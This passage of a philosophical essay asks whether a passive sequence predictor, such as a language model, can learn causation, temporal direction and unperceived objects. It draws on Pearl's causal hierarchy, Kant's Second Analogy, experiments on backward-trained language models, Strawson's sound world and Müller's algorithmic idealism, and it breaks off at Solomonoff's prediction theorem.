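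Price seems right about control, but the argument is less convincing about causes in general. The angels live among millions of people who act. They could watch experimenters induce doughnut cravings in strangers and find that most of those strangers had not grown up in Berlin. An IGNUS could learn this way which correlations survive when somebody interferes, without interfering itself. The trees in Dummett's reversed world have nobody to watch, so they would have to work everything out from events that nobody interferes with.

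### The barometer and the storm

Suppose the trees can see a barometer that reads either low or high each evening. The reading is low with probability 0.3. There is a storm that night after 80% of low readings and 10% of high ones, and each day is independent of the rest. The overall chance of a storm is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31.

At least two mechanisms would produce this pattern. In one, air pressure affects both the barometer and the storm. The pressure is low on 30% of evenings, the barometer shows it accurately, and low pressure causes a storm 80% of the time. In the other, the needle moves at random and its position causes the storm. The trees know no meteorology, so they can't dismiss this second mechanism as absurd.

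| | Pressure drives both | Barometer drives the storm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a low reading | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Chance of a storm after a low reading | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chance of a storm after a high reading | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of a storm if someone forces the reading low | 0.31 | 0.8 |

If air pressure causes both the barometer reading and the storm, pushing the needle down leaves the chance of a storm at 0.31, because the pressure doesn't change, but if the reading causes the storm, the chance rises to 0.8. Yet both models give the same probability to every possible sequence of readings and storms, so a predictor would have no reason to prefer one to the other, however long it watched. The order of events doesn't help either, since the reading comes before the storm in both models.

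The computer scientist Judea Pearl marks the distinction with the word "do". P(storm | low) is the probability of a storm given that the reading is low, and P(storm | do(low)) is the probability if someone sets it low. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two dice. If their sum is 2, both dice show 1, so their difference is 0. But if somebody misreports the sum as 2, the chance that their difference is 0 remains 1/6.

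Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels.

| Level | Activity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Associational | Seeing | The barometer reads low. How likely is a storm? |
| Interventional | Doing | If someone sets the barometer to low, how likely is a storm? |
| Counterfactual | Imagining | The barometer read low and a storm came. Would it have come if someone had held the needle at high? |

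A complete set of answers at one level fixes the answers at the levels below. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) observes that seeing is the case in which the intervention is empty. Inferring answers at a higher level is harder, even for someone who can do experiments. Suppose the barometer reading causes storms, and consider two cases. In the first, a storm would come whatever the reading on 10% of nights, only if the reading were low on 70%, and not at all on 20%. In the second, a storm would come only if the reading were low on 80% of nights, only if it were high on 10%, and not at all on 10%. In both cases, forcing the needle low gives storms on 80% of nights, and forcing it high gives them on 10%. But after a low reading and a storm, the chance that the storm would have come even with a high reading is 0.1/0.8, or 12.5%, in the first case and zero in the second.

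### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that gaps like these are typical in structural causal models. Such a model lists variables and gives each one a rule that sets its value from some of the other variables and from background factors outside the model. It also assigns probabilities to the background factors. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value and leaves the other rules unchanged.

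Their causal hierarchy theorem is that for almost every such model, the facts at one level do not determine all the facts at the next. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions between the levels of seeing and doing, so for every model there is another that matches all its observations but gives a different result for some intervention.

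When the variables depend on one another, we can construct the rival by letting one hidden factor drive them all, as air pressure does in the barometer case. When they don't, we can add an effect that never shows up. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a treatment and a recovery that look like two independent coin tosses, so that half the patients recover whether or not they get the treatment. One explanation is that the treatment does nothing, and another is that a quarter of the patients would recover only with the treatment but never happen to receive it. If doctors treated everyone, half would recover under the first explanation and three-quarters under the second.

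*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies the same problem in deterministic models, where two models can both match the whole recorded history and still differ under intervention. It measures how far one must depart from that history before the difference appears.

The theorem limits what can be learned from a sequence, but a predictor might still happen to contain the pressure model and so have the right answer about forcing the needle. But its success in predicting the sequence would give neither it nor anyone examining it a reason to prefer that answer to 0.8. Laplace's intellect avoids this problem because it starts with the mechanisms, without having to infer them.

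### Interventions without agents

The rows of the barometer table differ only when something, not necessarily a person, sets the needle independently of the pressure. Woodward defines causation by interventions but leaves agents out of the definition. Roughly, the barometer causes the storm if some intervention on the barometer would change the storm. An intervention is any event, such as a person moving the needle, that sets the barometer's reading and can affect the storm only through that reading.

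Woodward also argued that free action is the wrong test for causation. If an experimenter freely chooses to give patients a useless drug, they may recover because of the attention. Recovery is then correlated with the drug, even though the drug didn't cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* likewise treats free action as an inadequate basis for the theory and uses interventions instead.

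It helps the trees if an intervention doesn't require an agent. Suppose some barometers have a fault that makes the needle stick at low, and the makers have marked these with a red dot. The trees find that storms follow on 31% of nights near the faulty barometers. If low readings caused storms, the figure would be 80%. This is a natural experiment, in which events that nobody arranged serve as an intervention. The trees don't move the needles, and the experiment would be just as good if no agent had ever existed.

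But the trees have to recognise such an event as an intervention. If damp air made needles stick and also affected storms, the comparison would be worthless. Woodward accepts that whether an event counts as an intervention depends on what caused it and what else it causes. The theorem applies again to the larger set of variables, so the trees still can't settle the matter from their records of dots, readings and storms without some assumption about how causes work.

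### Assumptions that let an observer infer causes

Bareinboim and colleagues stress that their theorem does not prove in general that observers can't find causes. Causal discovery, the search for causal structure in observations, relies on added assumptions. David Papineau discusses two of them. Reichenbach's principle holds that two correlated quantities must have some causal link. Faithfulness holds that causally linked quantities must be correlated, which rules out, for example, two influences that exactly cancel.

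With these assumptions, the trees could infer something like air pressure without ever having seen it or acted on anything. Red dots are correlated with low readings but not with storms. If low readings caused storms, then by faithfulness the dots would be correlated with storms too, so low readings don't cause storms. Readings and storms are still correlated, so by Reichenbach's principle there must be some causal link between them. If causes never come after their effects, the storm can't have moved the needle the evening before, so the readings and the storm must have a hidden common cause.

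Much depends on the assumptions here. Faithfulness excludes the treatment that works only on patients who never receive it, although nothing in those patients' records could exclude it. Researchers often accept faithfulness because exact cancellation would be a remarkable accident. That is reasonable, but it is a view about causes that the trees couldn't get from the sequence. They would have to hold it already or have it built in as an inductive bias, the kind of rule a learner tends to adopt when the data allow several.

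Scientists, too, can often only observe. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) points out that it would be unethical to put pregnant women under stress to see how it affects their babies. Researchers instead assume a diagram of which variables can influence which, then work out whether the diagram and the observations together determine the effect. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) calls a causal structure identifiable when it is the only one that matches the data, and notes that two structures that both match may still predict different effects for an intervention.

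Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, defend a view closer to Dummett's account of how people get causal beliefs. They argue that a system can predict signals, even human language, without any contact with what the signals stand for, but that it must act and receive feedback to understand causes. They think a digital environment would be enough for this, and that a program could not generalise beyond its training without interaction.

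The red dots suggest that this is too strong. Interaction makes learning about causes much easier, because an agent that moves a needle according to a coin toss knows that air pressure didn't determine the reading. An observer has to find or assume such independence, which is a serious disadvantage but doesn't make learning about causes impossible.

### What capable agents must contain

Two theorems by researchers at Google DeepMind appear to strengthen the case for crediting AI systems with models of the world. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a decision based on what it observes. The agent's regret is the amount by which its expected payoff falls short of the best possible. If its regret is zero under a large class of interventions on the variables around it, then for almost all such decision problems, the agent's choices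 are enough to reconstruct the causal model of everything that influences the payoff. If the regret is small, they are enough to reconstruct an approximate model, with errors that grow roughly in proportion to the regret.

The barometer example shows why. Suppose a skipper stays in port whenever a storm is more likely than not, and someone tells her that a child has pushed the needle to low. If pressure causes both the barometer reading and the storm, the chance of a storm is 0.31 and she should sail. If the barometer reading causes the storm, the chance is 0.8 and she should stay. A skipper who reliably makes the right choice must have something in her that distinguishes the two models. The proof extends this idea to many mixtures of interventions, such as a needle that someone may or may not have pushed. The points where the agent's choice changes determine the probabilities in the causal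 model.

The theorem also covers forecasting, because the decision can be a prediction that doesn't affect the world. So it would apply to a predictor that stayed accurate when people intervened on any of the relevant variables, including the needle's position. But a next-state predictor normally has to be accurate only on sequences like those it learned from. If nobody moved needles in those sequences, both barometer models predict them perfectly. Richens and Everitt point out that which of two variables causes the other generally can't be determined from their observed probabilities, and that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data don't determine. A predictor that only observed would need suitable assumptions, or luck, for the theorem to apply to it.

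Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result about agents that pursue goals. Their agent lives in an environment with a finite number of states, all of which it can see, and its actions affect which state comes next. It receives goals made up of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, and n is the largest number of steps. An agent with failure rate δ achieves each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to some particular next state. The agent's choices then determine an estimate of P whose error is at most

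√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P is 1/2, and the agent does at least half as well as the best possible agent on goals of up to 101 steps, the error is at most 0.1. The probabilities are estimated by offering the agent two incompatible goals and seeing which it pursues. For instance, it might have to choose between making an action succeed at most 60 times in 100 and making it succeed more than 60 times. Varying that threshold until the agent's choice switches shows roughly how often the action succeeds. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the probabilities with low average error, even though their agents failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see the whole state or that choose partly at random.

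None of this applies to a passive predictor, which pursues no goals and so makes no choices from which to recover a model. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent interested only in the immediate result of its next action need not contain a world model. This second result does not extend to systems that predict one step ahead. If a short-sighted agent goes left, this shows at most that left is no worse than right, whereas a predictor gives the probability of the next state outright. The predictor therefore has a world model in their sense almost by definition, at least for an environment in which nobody acts. It may still lack any account of how the next state would depend on an action.

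Even the agents in the theorem can lack some causal information. If two variables change in the same step, the probabilities of the next state don't determine which one affects the other. Richens and colleagues also decline to draw conclusions about what the agent knows, since the theorem shows that the agent's choices encode a model, but not whether the agent uses one.

A predictor could learn how states depend on actions by watching somebody else act, or by reading reports of what people did, as language models do. If it sees everything that influences the actor, then what follows an action it watches is also what would follow if it acted itself. Otherwise its predictions about its own actions can be badly wrong. For example, a lighthouse keeper's knee might ache before storms, and the keeper might turn the barometer's needle to low whenever it aches. Trees that see the keeper turn the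 needle and a storm follow, but don't know about the knee, could wrongly infer that turning the needle causes storms.

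## Kant's house and ship, or the order of perceptions and the order of events

The trees recorded dots, readings and storms, and took the order of their records to be the order of events. Immanuel Kant thought this step needs a justification. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he pointed out that our perceptions come one after another whatever we look at, so one perception following another doesn't show that anything has happened.

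A system can go through a succession of representations without representing that one came before another. A thermometer is in one state at dawn and another at noon, but nothing in it represents noon as later than dawn. To represent the order, a system needs something that represents both moments together and the relation between them, as a numbered list does. Transformers have something like this, because they can use their whole history along with the position of each item. But a numbered list of inputs gives only the order in which they arrived. Kant asked how anyone gets from that order to the order of events in the world.

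### The Second Analogy

Someone looking at a house can view it from the roof down, from the basement up, or from left to right, and won't conclude that one part came into being before another. Someone watching a ship move downstream also has one view after another, but couldn't have seen the ship lower down the river before seeing it higher up.

Kant argued that we can't learn the order of events from perception alone, because we don't perceive time itself. Imagination doesn't help, since it can put two states in either order. He concluded that we must think of the ship's movement as following, by a rule, from something that preceded it, which means applying the concept of cause.

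Kant called this argument the Second Analogy. Hutton (2021), in *Kant, Causation and Laws of Nature*, summarises it in four steps, which are roughly these:

1. A person can represent an event only if something makes the order of their perceptions non-arbitrary.
2. Only the concept of cause can do that, through the assumption that the event has a cause.
3. So people must represent every event as having a cause.
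4. So every event in the world of appearances has a cause.

The last step depends on Kant's idealism, his view that the objects we know are appearances, whose order comes partly from the mind, rather than things as they are in themselves. Without this view, step 3 would show only how people have to think.

The ship's position upstream need not cause its position downstream, because the cause may be the current. Nor does a cause have to precede its effect by any measurable interval. A lead ball resting on a cushion and the hollow beneath it exist at the same time. Kant found their order by using what was in effect an intervention. If someone lays the ball on a smooth cushion, a hollow follows, but a cushion that already has a hollow doesn't produce a lead ball.

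Kant used the example of a stone in the sun, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to show what constant succession lacks. "When the sun shines on the stone, it gets warm" connects two perceptions, while "the sun warms the stone" adds that the warmth has to follow. People learn from experience what causes what, but Kant denied that they could learn from experience that an effect has to follow its cause. A next-state predictor's probabilities seem to match only the first sentence.

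### Strawson's objection and the replies

P. F. Strawson wrote in *The Bounds of Sense* (1966) that Kant's proof proceeds by "a non sequitur of numbing grossness". Arthur Lovejoy had made a similar charge in 1906. Cao's *A Defense of the Second Analogy* quotes the passage where Strawson explains where the argument goes wrong.

Suppose someone watches a ship go from A to B, and light takes equally long to reach them from both places. Then they necessarily see the ship at A before they see it at B. This necessity is conceptual, since it follows from what it means to watch a change without unequal delays. The example of the two lamps with cables of different lengths showed why the condition about delays matters. Kant concludes that the ship's move from A to B was itself necessary, given what went before. But "necessary" first applied to the order of the perceptions and now applies to the change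 perceived, and its sense has shifted from conceptual to causal.

If an atom decayed without a cause while a detector was monitoring it, the detector would still have to register the intact atom before the decayed one. That fixed order wouldn't show that anything had made the atom decay.

Rosen (1997), in *The Second Analogy*, replies that Strawson starts the argument too late, because he assumes that the observer is already watching an event, while Kant was asking how anyone gets that far. The senses supply a series of perceptions A, B, C, D. The series is accurate as far as it goes, but "nothing in the sequence itself" determines whether these are perceptions of successive states of one thing or of parts that all exist together. Yet people do experience a world of objects and events, so they must already be applying rules that settle the matter. Rosen argues that these rules amount to causal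 laws, and that without them no one could experience the ship's voyage that Strawson takes for granted.

Other defenders also deny that Kant inferred causes from the fixed order of perceptions. Cao reports that Lewis Beck takes this order only as evidence that an event has occurred, and that Henry Allison thinks Strawson treats events as if they were independent of experience. On Cao's reading, an event must have a definite place in time, which it can get only by following from something earlier by a rule. Cao then considers someone who switches on a light just before pushing a door open. Either act could date the opening of the door, so it is unclear why the rule should pick out the push. Cao answers that the rules already contain the causal relations, which seems to assume what Kant had to prove.

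Rosen's reply clears Kant of the crude fallacy, but it still depends on the premise that only a rule about an event's causes could fix its place in time. This is doubtful, because even if the atom's decay had no cause, we could date it by the click it produces in the detector, using a rule about the decay's effects. Gerd Buchdahl defended a weaker claim on Kant's behalf, that people necessarily look for causal laws but may not find them. This claim is easier to believe, though Rosen doesn't think Kant meant it.

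Rosen finds a different difficulty in Kant. On Kant's account, people learn particular rules from experience, but they need such rules to have any experience of objects. This is perhaps less of a puzzle for a machine, because its makers can give it an inductive bias and it can revise its first rules as the data come in. But then some of what the machine treats as an event will depend on that bias.

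### A moving camera and a moving scene

Suppose a film shows a long painted wall sliding across the picture from right to left. Either the camera moved to the right past a wall that stood still, or the wall moved to the left past a camera that stood still. If s is the position of a mark on the wall and c is the position of the camera, the mark appears in the picture at

x = s − c.

Raising c by one unit per frame has the same effect on x as lowering s by one unit per frame. A system that predicts video frames receives only x, so it can predict every frame correctly by shifting the whole picture to the left, without determining what moved.

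A system that only predicts successive states could perhaps apply Kant's test to a large collection of films, since cameras pass over houses in both directions, whereas most drifting ships go downstream. But if every camera operator happened to film from left to right, the system would classify houses as events. It would also classify a ferry that crossed back and forth all day as a stationary object, like a house. These errors are possible because Kant's test depends on the orders in which someone could have seen the parts, and the films show only the orders in which they were filmed.

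A better clue is that a moving ship changes position relative to the riverbank, while a moving camera shifts the bank in the frame as well. A predictor biased towards the rule "if everything shifts together, the camera moved" would usually be right, because whole landscapes rarely move. It would be wrong if stagehands wound a painted backdrop past a fixed camera, and it could never detect the mistake from the frames alone.

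Somebody who controls the camera can stop it, and if the picture keeps moving, the scene is moving. They can also reverse the camera and see the parts of the wall return in the opposite order, but reversing it won't bring a ship back upstream. A system that never moves the camera can't run these tests, but it might receive a record of the camera's motor along with the frames. It could then tell the two cases apart, since the motor runs only when the camera pans across the wall. Without that record, a gust of wind that shook the tripod could still serve as a natural experiment, like the barometers with sticking needles. In either case, the predictor would need to treat the motor signal or the jolt as something that changes the view without moving the wall, which is roughly the sort of causal rule Kant had in mind.

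### Before and after, and now

Even a predictor that had the order of events right might not know which of them was happening now. The philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart drew this distinction in 1908. His B series orders events as earlier or later than one another. These relations never change, so if the ship passes the mill before the bridge, that is always true. His A series orders events as past, present or future, and an event's place in it changes, as when the ship's passing the bridge is first future, then present, then past.

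A passenger with a complete railway timetable and no clock knows which of the day's trains come earlier and which later (their B series), but not whether to hurry for one. Philosophers disagree about whether the passenger lacks a fact about time or only knowledge of their own place in it, but either way the passenger can't work it out from the timetable.

A next-state predictor's latest input divides what it has received from what it must predict, but this division does not by itself give the predictor a "now". A predictor of film frames works in the same way on a live broadcast and on a film from 1950, in which the "next" frame is decades old. For the predictor, "next" means only "after this item in the sequence", which is a B relation. When the input comes from a live camera, the latest frame does show the present, give or take a delay, but the predictor need not represent the difference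 between a broadcast and a recording.

### Whether a sequence shows its direction

A recording of a traffic light that cycles through red, amber, green, amber shows the same cycle when played backwards. If the light instead cycled through red, green, amber, the reversed recording would show red, amber, green, and anyone could tell the two recordings apart. But someone who had never seen a traffic light couldn't tell which one was reversed.

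*Machine learning the arrow of time in solid-state spins* (2026) reports an experiment on quantum systems that illustrates the difference. Physicists recorded spins in a solid during processes running forward and backward. A neural network trained on 72,000 labelled recordings identified the direction of new ones with 92% accuracy. A clustering program, working without labels, sorted the recordings into two groups that matched the two directions about 91% of the time. Such a program can separate the two kinds of recording, but somebody else has to identify which kind is forward. When the researchers retrained the network on simulated recordings in which the spins evolved coherently, its accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing.

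For an ideal predictor, a sequence is no easier to predict in its true direction than in reverse, by the chain rule, as with Dummett's trees. Researchers usually score a prediction by its loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the predictor gave to the actual item. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the losses add up to −ln p(x₁, …, xₙ) in both directions.

The loss can fall in different places, however. Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, give the example of a language that consists of the 81 multiplications of two numbers from 1 to 9. For 3 × 4 = 12, an ideal predictor has these losses:

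| Direction | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 | 4.4 |
| Backwards | 0 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 4.4 |

A system that predicts 3 × 4 = 12 from left to right can only guess the two factors, but they determine the product. If it predicts from right to left, the final 2 narrows the 81 possible multiplications to 12, the 1 narrows them to four, and the 4 leaves only one. The whole equation has a probability of 1/81 in either direction.

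Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Reversal Invariance*, goes further and argues that training is insensitive to the direction of text, so models trained on normal and reversed text should have indistinguishable learning curves. The proof seems to reverse both the text and the direction of reading, which leaves the task unchanged. But Sahasrabudhe is right that equal predictability doesn't make a text statistically the same as its reversal.

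### Language models trained backwards

Papadopoulos and colleagues trained pairs of language models that differed only in direction, one predicting the next token and the other the previous one. In English, the forward model ended with a loss of 2.88 per token and the backward model with 2.902. The gap was small but consistent, and it appeared in all eight languages of the main experiments once the models were large enough. It also grew with the length of text that a model could consult. The extra loss of the backward model, as a percentage of the forward model's, generally rose with size:

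| Parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) | French | English |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 million | 0.15% | −0.33% |
| 55.6 million | 1.64% | 0.26% |
| 405 million | 2.65% | 0.76% |

Since the ideal losses are equal, the gap must come from what real models can represent or learn. To show how this could happen, Papadopoulos and colleagues built an artificial language in which each line gives two prime numbers below 100,000, the smaller first, and then their product. The ideal total loss is 17.64 in both directions. The forward model's loss fell to 22.2 because it learned to multiply fairly well. The backward model's loss fell only to about 30 because it had to recognise products of two primes and then factor them. Given the product, it extracted less than one bit of information about the larger prime.

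Ordinary prose contains little factoring, so Papadopoulos and colleagues also offer a more general explanation. A simple rule often has a complicated inverse. If people can teach each other only changes to a language that are simple for someone who reads forwards, the language will tend to become harder for someone who reads backwards. This is plausible, but their evidence comes from artificial languages.

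Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, proved that the ideal total loss is the same for any fixed order of the tokens, even a scrambled one. They criticised earlier experiments, partly because Papadopoulos and colleagues had retrained the program that cuts text into tokens on reversed text. That criticism seems to apply only to a check, since the main models used the same tokens in both directions. Under stricter conditions, Luo and colleagues trained 27 models on neuroscience papers. The forward models again did slightly better than the backward ones, by a margin that widened with model size, and models trained on scrambled text did far worse than either. A real model's loss therefore depends on how well the token order suits the model, and the direction of time is at most one influence on that.

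The gap also appears in larger models. In *LEDOM*, Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained backward models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, which learned more slowly than forward models of the same size and ended with a higher loss. The larger backward model answered 39% of the questions in a trivia test, against 57% for the forward one. Yin and colleagues suggest that the words before a given word are more informative, on average, than the words after it, but over whole texts the chain rule makes the two averages equal. A finite model may instead use more of the available information in one direction than in the other.

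Some results do not favour the forward direction. *Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models learn both directions equally well, though Luo and colleagues criticise its set-up. In *Reversal Blessing*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that backward models did better on several multiple-choice tests, including some that test logical reasoning. This is compatible with a small forward advantage in prediction loss, because loss and task success are different measures.

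Even a large advantage would concern the order of words, which can differ from the order of events. A description of a house may run from roof to basement, and a news report may begin with the outcome. *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models* (2026) compares the probabilities that one model, GPT-2, gives to a text and to its reversal. Reversing every token mostly destroys the grammar, so the more informative comparison reverses the order of the sentences and leaves each one intact. In that comparison, the difference is larger for passages that describe a causal sequence than for passages whose sentences could come in any order.

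*Reversing the text is not reversing the path* (Taguchi, 2026) reanalysed these passages by scoring each one's four sentences in all 24 possible orders. The original order tended to score near the top whether or not the passage was causal. Only 8% to 15% of its typical advantage was attributable to causal order, and the rest came from its being the order the passage was written in. Even that 8% to 15% depends on labels that record what kind of passage a language model was asked to write, and whether the passages were causal was not independently checked.

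Probabilities alone don't pick out a direction, but adding a preference for simple mechanisms might. *What Does a Discrete Diffusion Model Learn?* (2026) gives an example from programs that learn to generate text by undoing random damage to it. Restoring a damaged word requires knowledge of the words around it, while damaging it doesn't. Even so, the complete probabilities of the process favour neither direction. An asymmetry appears only if we require the starting state and the mechanism to be independent, as they are when the damage runs forwards. Dummett's reversed world fails the same requirement, because its molecules have to be in just the right places to throw an apple onto a tree.

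### The memory that each direction needs

A sequence can be equally predictable forwards and backwards, yet require a predictor to remember more in one direction than in the other. Crutchfield, Ellison and Mahoney proved this in *Time's Barbed Arrow* (2009) for stationary processes, whose statistics stay the same over time. Their example is a machine that produces a random bit. If the bit is 1, the machine adds another 1. If it is 0, the machine adds a second random bit and then a 1. The output therefore consists of the blocks 11, 001 and 011, without gaps between them.

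A forward reader who has found the start of a block always knows whether the next bit is the first of a block, the extra random bit or the closing 1, and so needs three memory states. A backward reader meets the closing 1 first. If the next bit is also 1, the block may be 11, which is now complete, or 011, which still has a 0 to come. Keeping track of such possibilities takes four states. When both random bits are fair, the best forward predictor stores 1.52 bits on average and the best backward predictor 1.85, although the uncertainty is 0.6 bits per symbol in both directions.

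Here, the direction that takes less memory is the one in which the machine runs, but this isn't a general rule. An engineer could build a machine that produced the same sequence in reverse, and predicting its output would then take more memory than reconstructing its past. A predictor that reads in only one direction doesn't reveal this difference. To find it, someone has to work out the best predictor for each direction and compare the two, and they would still have to assume that natural processes tend to run in the direction that takes less memory.

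## Strawson's world of sounds and Müller's observer

A system could put events in the right order and still have no idea that they happened to anything that outlasted them. P. F. Strawson, who criticized Kant's argument about the ship, had examined a similar case in *Individuals* (1959). Kant held that people need the idea of space to experience things as existing apart from themselves. Strawson tested this by imagining a being that experiences only sound, and asking whether it could have the idea of something that exists even when the being doesn't hear it.

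Santarcangelo and Terrone (2015), in *Sounds and Other Denizens of Time*, discuss the case and the dispute that followed. They call the hearer Hero, following the philosopher Gareth Evans. Ordinary hearing usually gives some sense of distance and direction, and some philosophers doubt that anyone could hear a sound as having no location. Santarcangelo and Terrone reply that Strawson only needs such a hearer to be possible. The doubt hardly applies to a next-state predictor that receives musical notes as numbers.

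### The same sound again

Suppose Hero hears a tune, then nothing, then the tune again. He may have heard one thing twice, or two things that are exactly alike. Philosophers call the first numerical sameness and the second qualitative sameness. Bayne (2005), in *Strawson and the "Space" of Sound*, illustrates the difference with the string "bacad", in which the two a's are the same letter but separate marks. Hero can't tell which kind of sameness he has found by comparing the two stretches of sound, because two radio stations can broadcast the same recording.

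People usually settle such questions by thinking about where things were. Someone who plugs and then unplugs their ears beside a humming refrigerator takes the hum to be the same one because the refrigerator was there all along. For Strawson, space gives a thing somewhere to be while nobody perceives it. Hero has only time, and at any moment a sound seems to have nowhere to be except in his hearing.

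Strawson's substitute for space is a master-sound, a continuous tone with a distinctive timbre and constant loudness that Hero always hears. Its pitch varies, and the other sounds he hears vary with it, much as the station changes when someone turns a radio's tuning knob.

Suppose, for example, that the pitches are numbered from 0 to 100 and Hero can hear a certain eight-note tune only when the master-sound is near 60. He hears the first two notes, then the master-sound rises to 70 and the tune disappears. Five beats later the master-sound is back at 60 and he hears the eighth note. He can now make sense of the idea that the tune went on at 60 while he was at 70. A tune with the same notes near 30 would be a different tune, because it has a different position.

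A predictor of Hero's sequence would have to count the beats he missed, or it would predict the third note when he returned. Suppose also that the tune has a 0.1 probability of stopping for good on each beat he misses. The chance that it is still playing after five missed beats is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. But if Hero hears silence while the master-sound is at 60, the tune has stopped and the chance is zero. A good predictor must therefore distinguish that silence from the silence while he is away, when it needs a number that falls with every beat although nothing audible corresponds to it.

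This number may not be about an unheard tune. Phenomenalism is the view that statements about things nobody is perceiving are really statements about what somebody would perceive in the right conditions. John Stuart Mill, who held a version of it, defined matter in 1865 as a permanent possibility of sensation. A phenomenalist would take 0.59 to be the chance that Hero will hear the tune if the master-sound returns to 60, and would deny that there is any further fact about the tune in the meantime.

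Phenomenalism seems easier to defend in Hero's world than in ours. To say what someone would see on opening the kitchen door, we have to mention a door and a kitchen, which are themselves material things. In Hero's case, the condition "the master-sound is at 60" describes something he hears.

Strawson replied to a sceptic who thinks that, after a gap in observation, "the same" can only mean "alike". As Bayne reports the reply, people can doubt whether something is the same thing as before only if they sometimes accept that things are the same, so the sceptic has to rely on the scheme of lasting things to question it. This may be effective against a person who already thinks in terms of lasting things, but it does not show that a predictor thinks in those terms.

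### Evans's reply

Evans argued in "Things Without the Mind" (1980) that the master-sound explains how sounds come into and go out of Hero's hearing, but not what it is for them to exist while Hero doesn't hear them. He held that thinking of something as existing unperceived requires at least a simple theory of perception, in which people perceive a thing because it is there and because they are in the right place and condition to perceive it. Someone might then fail to hear the tune either because it isn't there or because they are in the wrong place or condition to hear it. The film of the sliding wall raised the same problem.

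A predictor that treats the two silences differently has something like this structure. But on Santarcangelo and Terrone's reading, Evans denied that the master-sound gives Hero a position. Without space nothing can be out of range, so Hero could miss an existing sound only through some failure of his own, such as being asleep. Strawson thought that Hero couldn't tell such a failure from the sound fading. Santarcangelo and Terrone reply that the two would seem different to him, just as seeing something blurrily differs from seeing it evaporate. A predictor that receives only notes doesn't have this difference to use, though a record of its microphone's faults would help, as a record of the camera's motor did.

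Evans also required lasting causal grounds, which are harder to supply. An unheard sound is at most a disposition to affect Hero if he were in the right condition. Evans thought that a disposition needs some permanent property to explain it, as the structure of sugar explains why a lump would dissolve in water. The properties that could do this, such as shape, size and position, belong to bodies, so he concluded that sounds which exist unheard need "space-occupying stuff" to ground them. Hero needs it too, since he must remain able to hear while he hears nothing.

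The predictor's 0.59 is a disposition concerning what Hero would hear if the master-sound returned to 60. This disposition has no ground, because nothing in the sequence corresponds to a violin or a loudspeaker that would explain why he would hear it.

Strawson replied the same year, arguing that sensory qualities need not depend on a mind. He described Seer, a being whose only sense is sight and whose world consists of patches of colour. The patches have no matter underneath, but they really are coloured, and they stay coloured when Seer can't see them. Seer's patches are in a space, however, and Hero's sounds are not, so Strawson asked, "If Seer survives, must Hero perish?" Santarcangelo and Terrone try to save Hero with a suggestion from the end of Strawson's chapter. Each inhabitant of the sound world could have its own master-sound, which would serve as an audible body. Two hearers would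 be in the same place when their master-sounds were at nearly the same pitch.

This gives Hero a reasonable substitute for position, but it doesn't explain why he would hear the tune on his return. Perhaps Strawson could say that such explanations have to stop somewhere. Chemists explain why sugar dissolves by the electric charges in its molecules, and having a charge also looks like a disposition to attract some things and repel others. If matter has no further ground, it seems unfair to demand one for sounds.

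### An observer without a world

Strawson described the sound world from outside and asked what Hero could make of it, whereas the physicist Markus Müller starts with an observer and does not assume a world outside it. *Law without law* (Müller, 2017) takes the question "What will I see next?" as basic. In this theory, an observer state is all the information in an observer at one moment, including memories and signals the observer is unaware of. Müller represents it as a finite string of 0s and 1s. The next state adds one bit to the end of the string, and the chance of each bit depends only on the string so far. Müller later named this general approach algorithmic idealism.

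Müller treats the rule that gives the chances as a law of nature, and the chances don't depend on what the observer expects. If an insect is crawling over the edge of a table, he says, its next state will probably be one of falling, even if the insect is not intelligent enough to expect anything. The predictor in this theory is therefore the rule, and the observer need not predict its own next state.

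The rule is algorithmic probability. Imagine a computer that can run every possible program, and that receives the results of fair coin tosses as its program. The algorithmic probability of a string x is the chance that the computer's output will begin with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)).

The sum covers every program p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the number of bits the computer has read when it prints the last bit of x. Each extra bit in a program halves its contribution, so strings that a short program can produce get most of the probability. The chance that x is followed by the bit b is M(xb)/M(x), adjusted so that the chances of 0 and 1 sum to 1.

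Suppose, unrealistically, that only two programs print 010101. One is 6 bits long and keeps alternating, while the other is 10 bits long and prints only 1s after that. They contribute 1/64 and 1/1,024, so the probability that the next bit is 0 is 16/17, or about 94%. Nobody can calculate the true values, because there is no general method for determining what every program will eventually print.

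Ray Solomonoff proposed this kind of prediction in the 1960s, and it comes with a strong guarantee. Suppose that the bits come from an unknown process μ, and that some algorithm could calculate μ's probabilities to any desired accuracy. Then, with probability 1,

M(b | x₁…xₙ) − μ(b | x₁…xₙ) → 0 as n grows.

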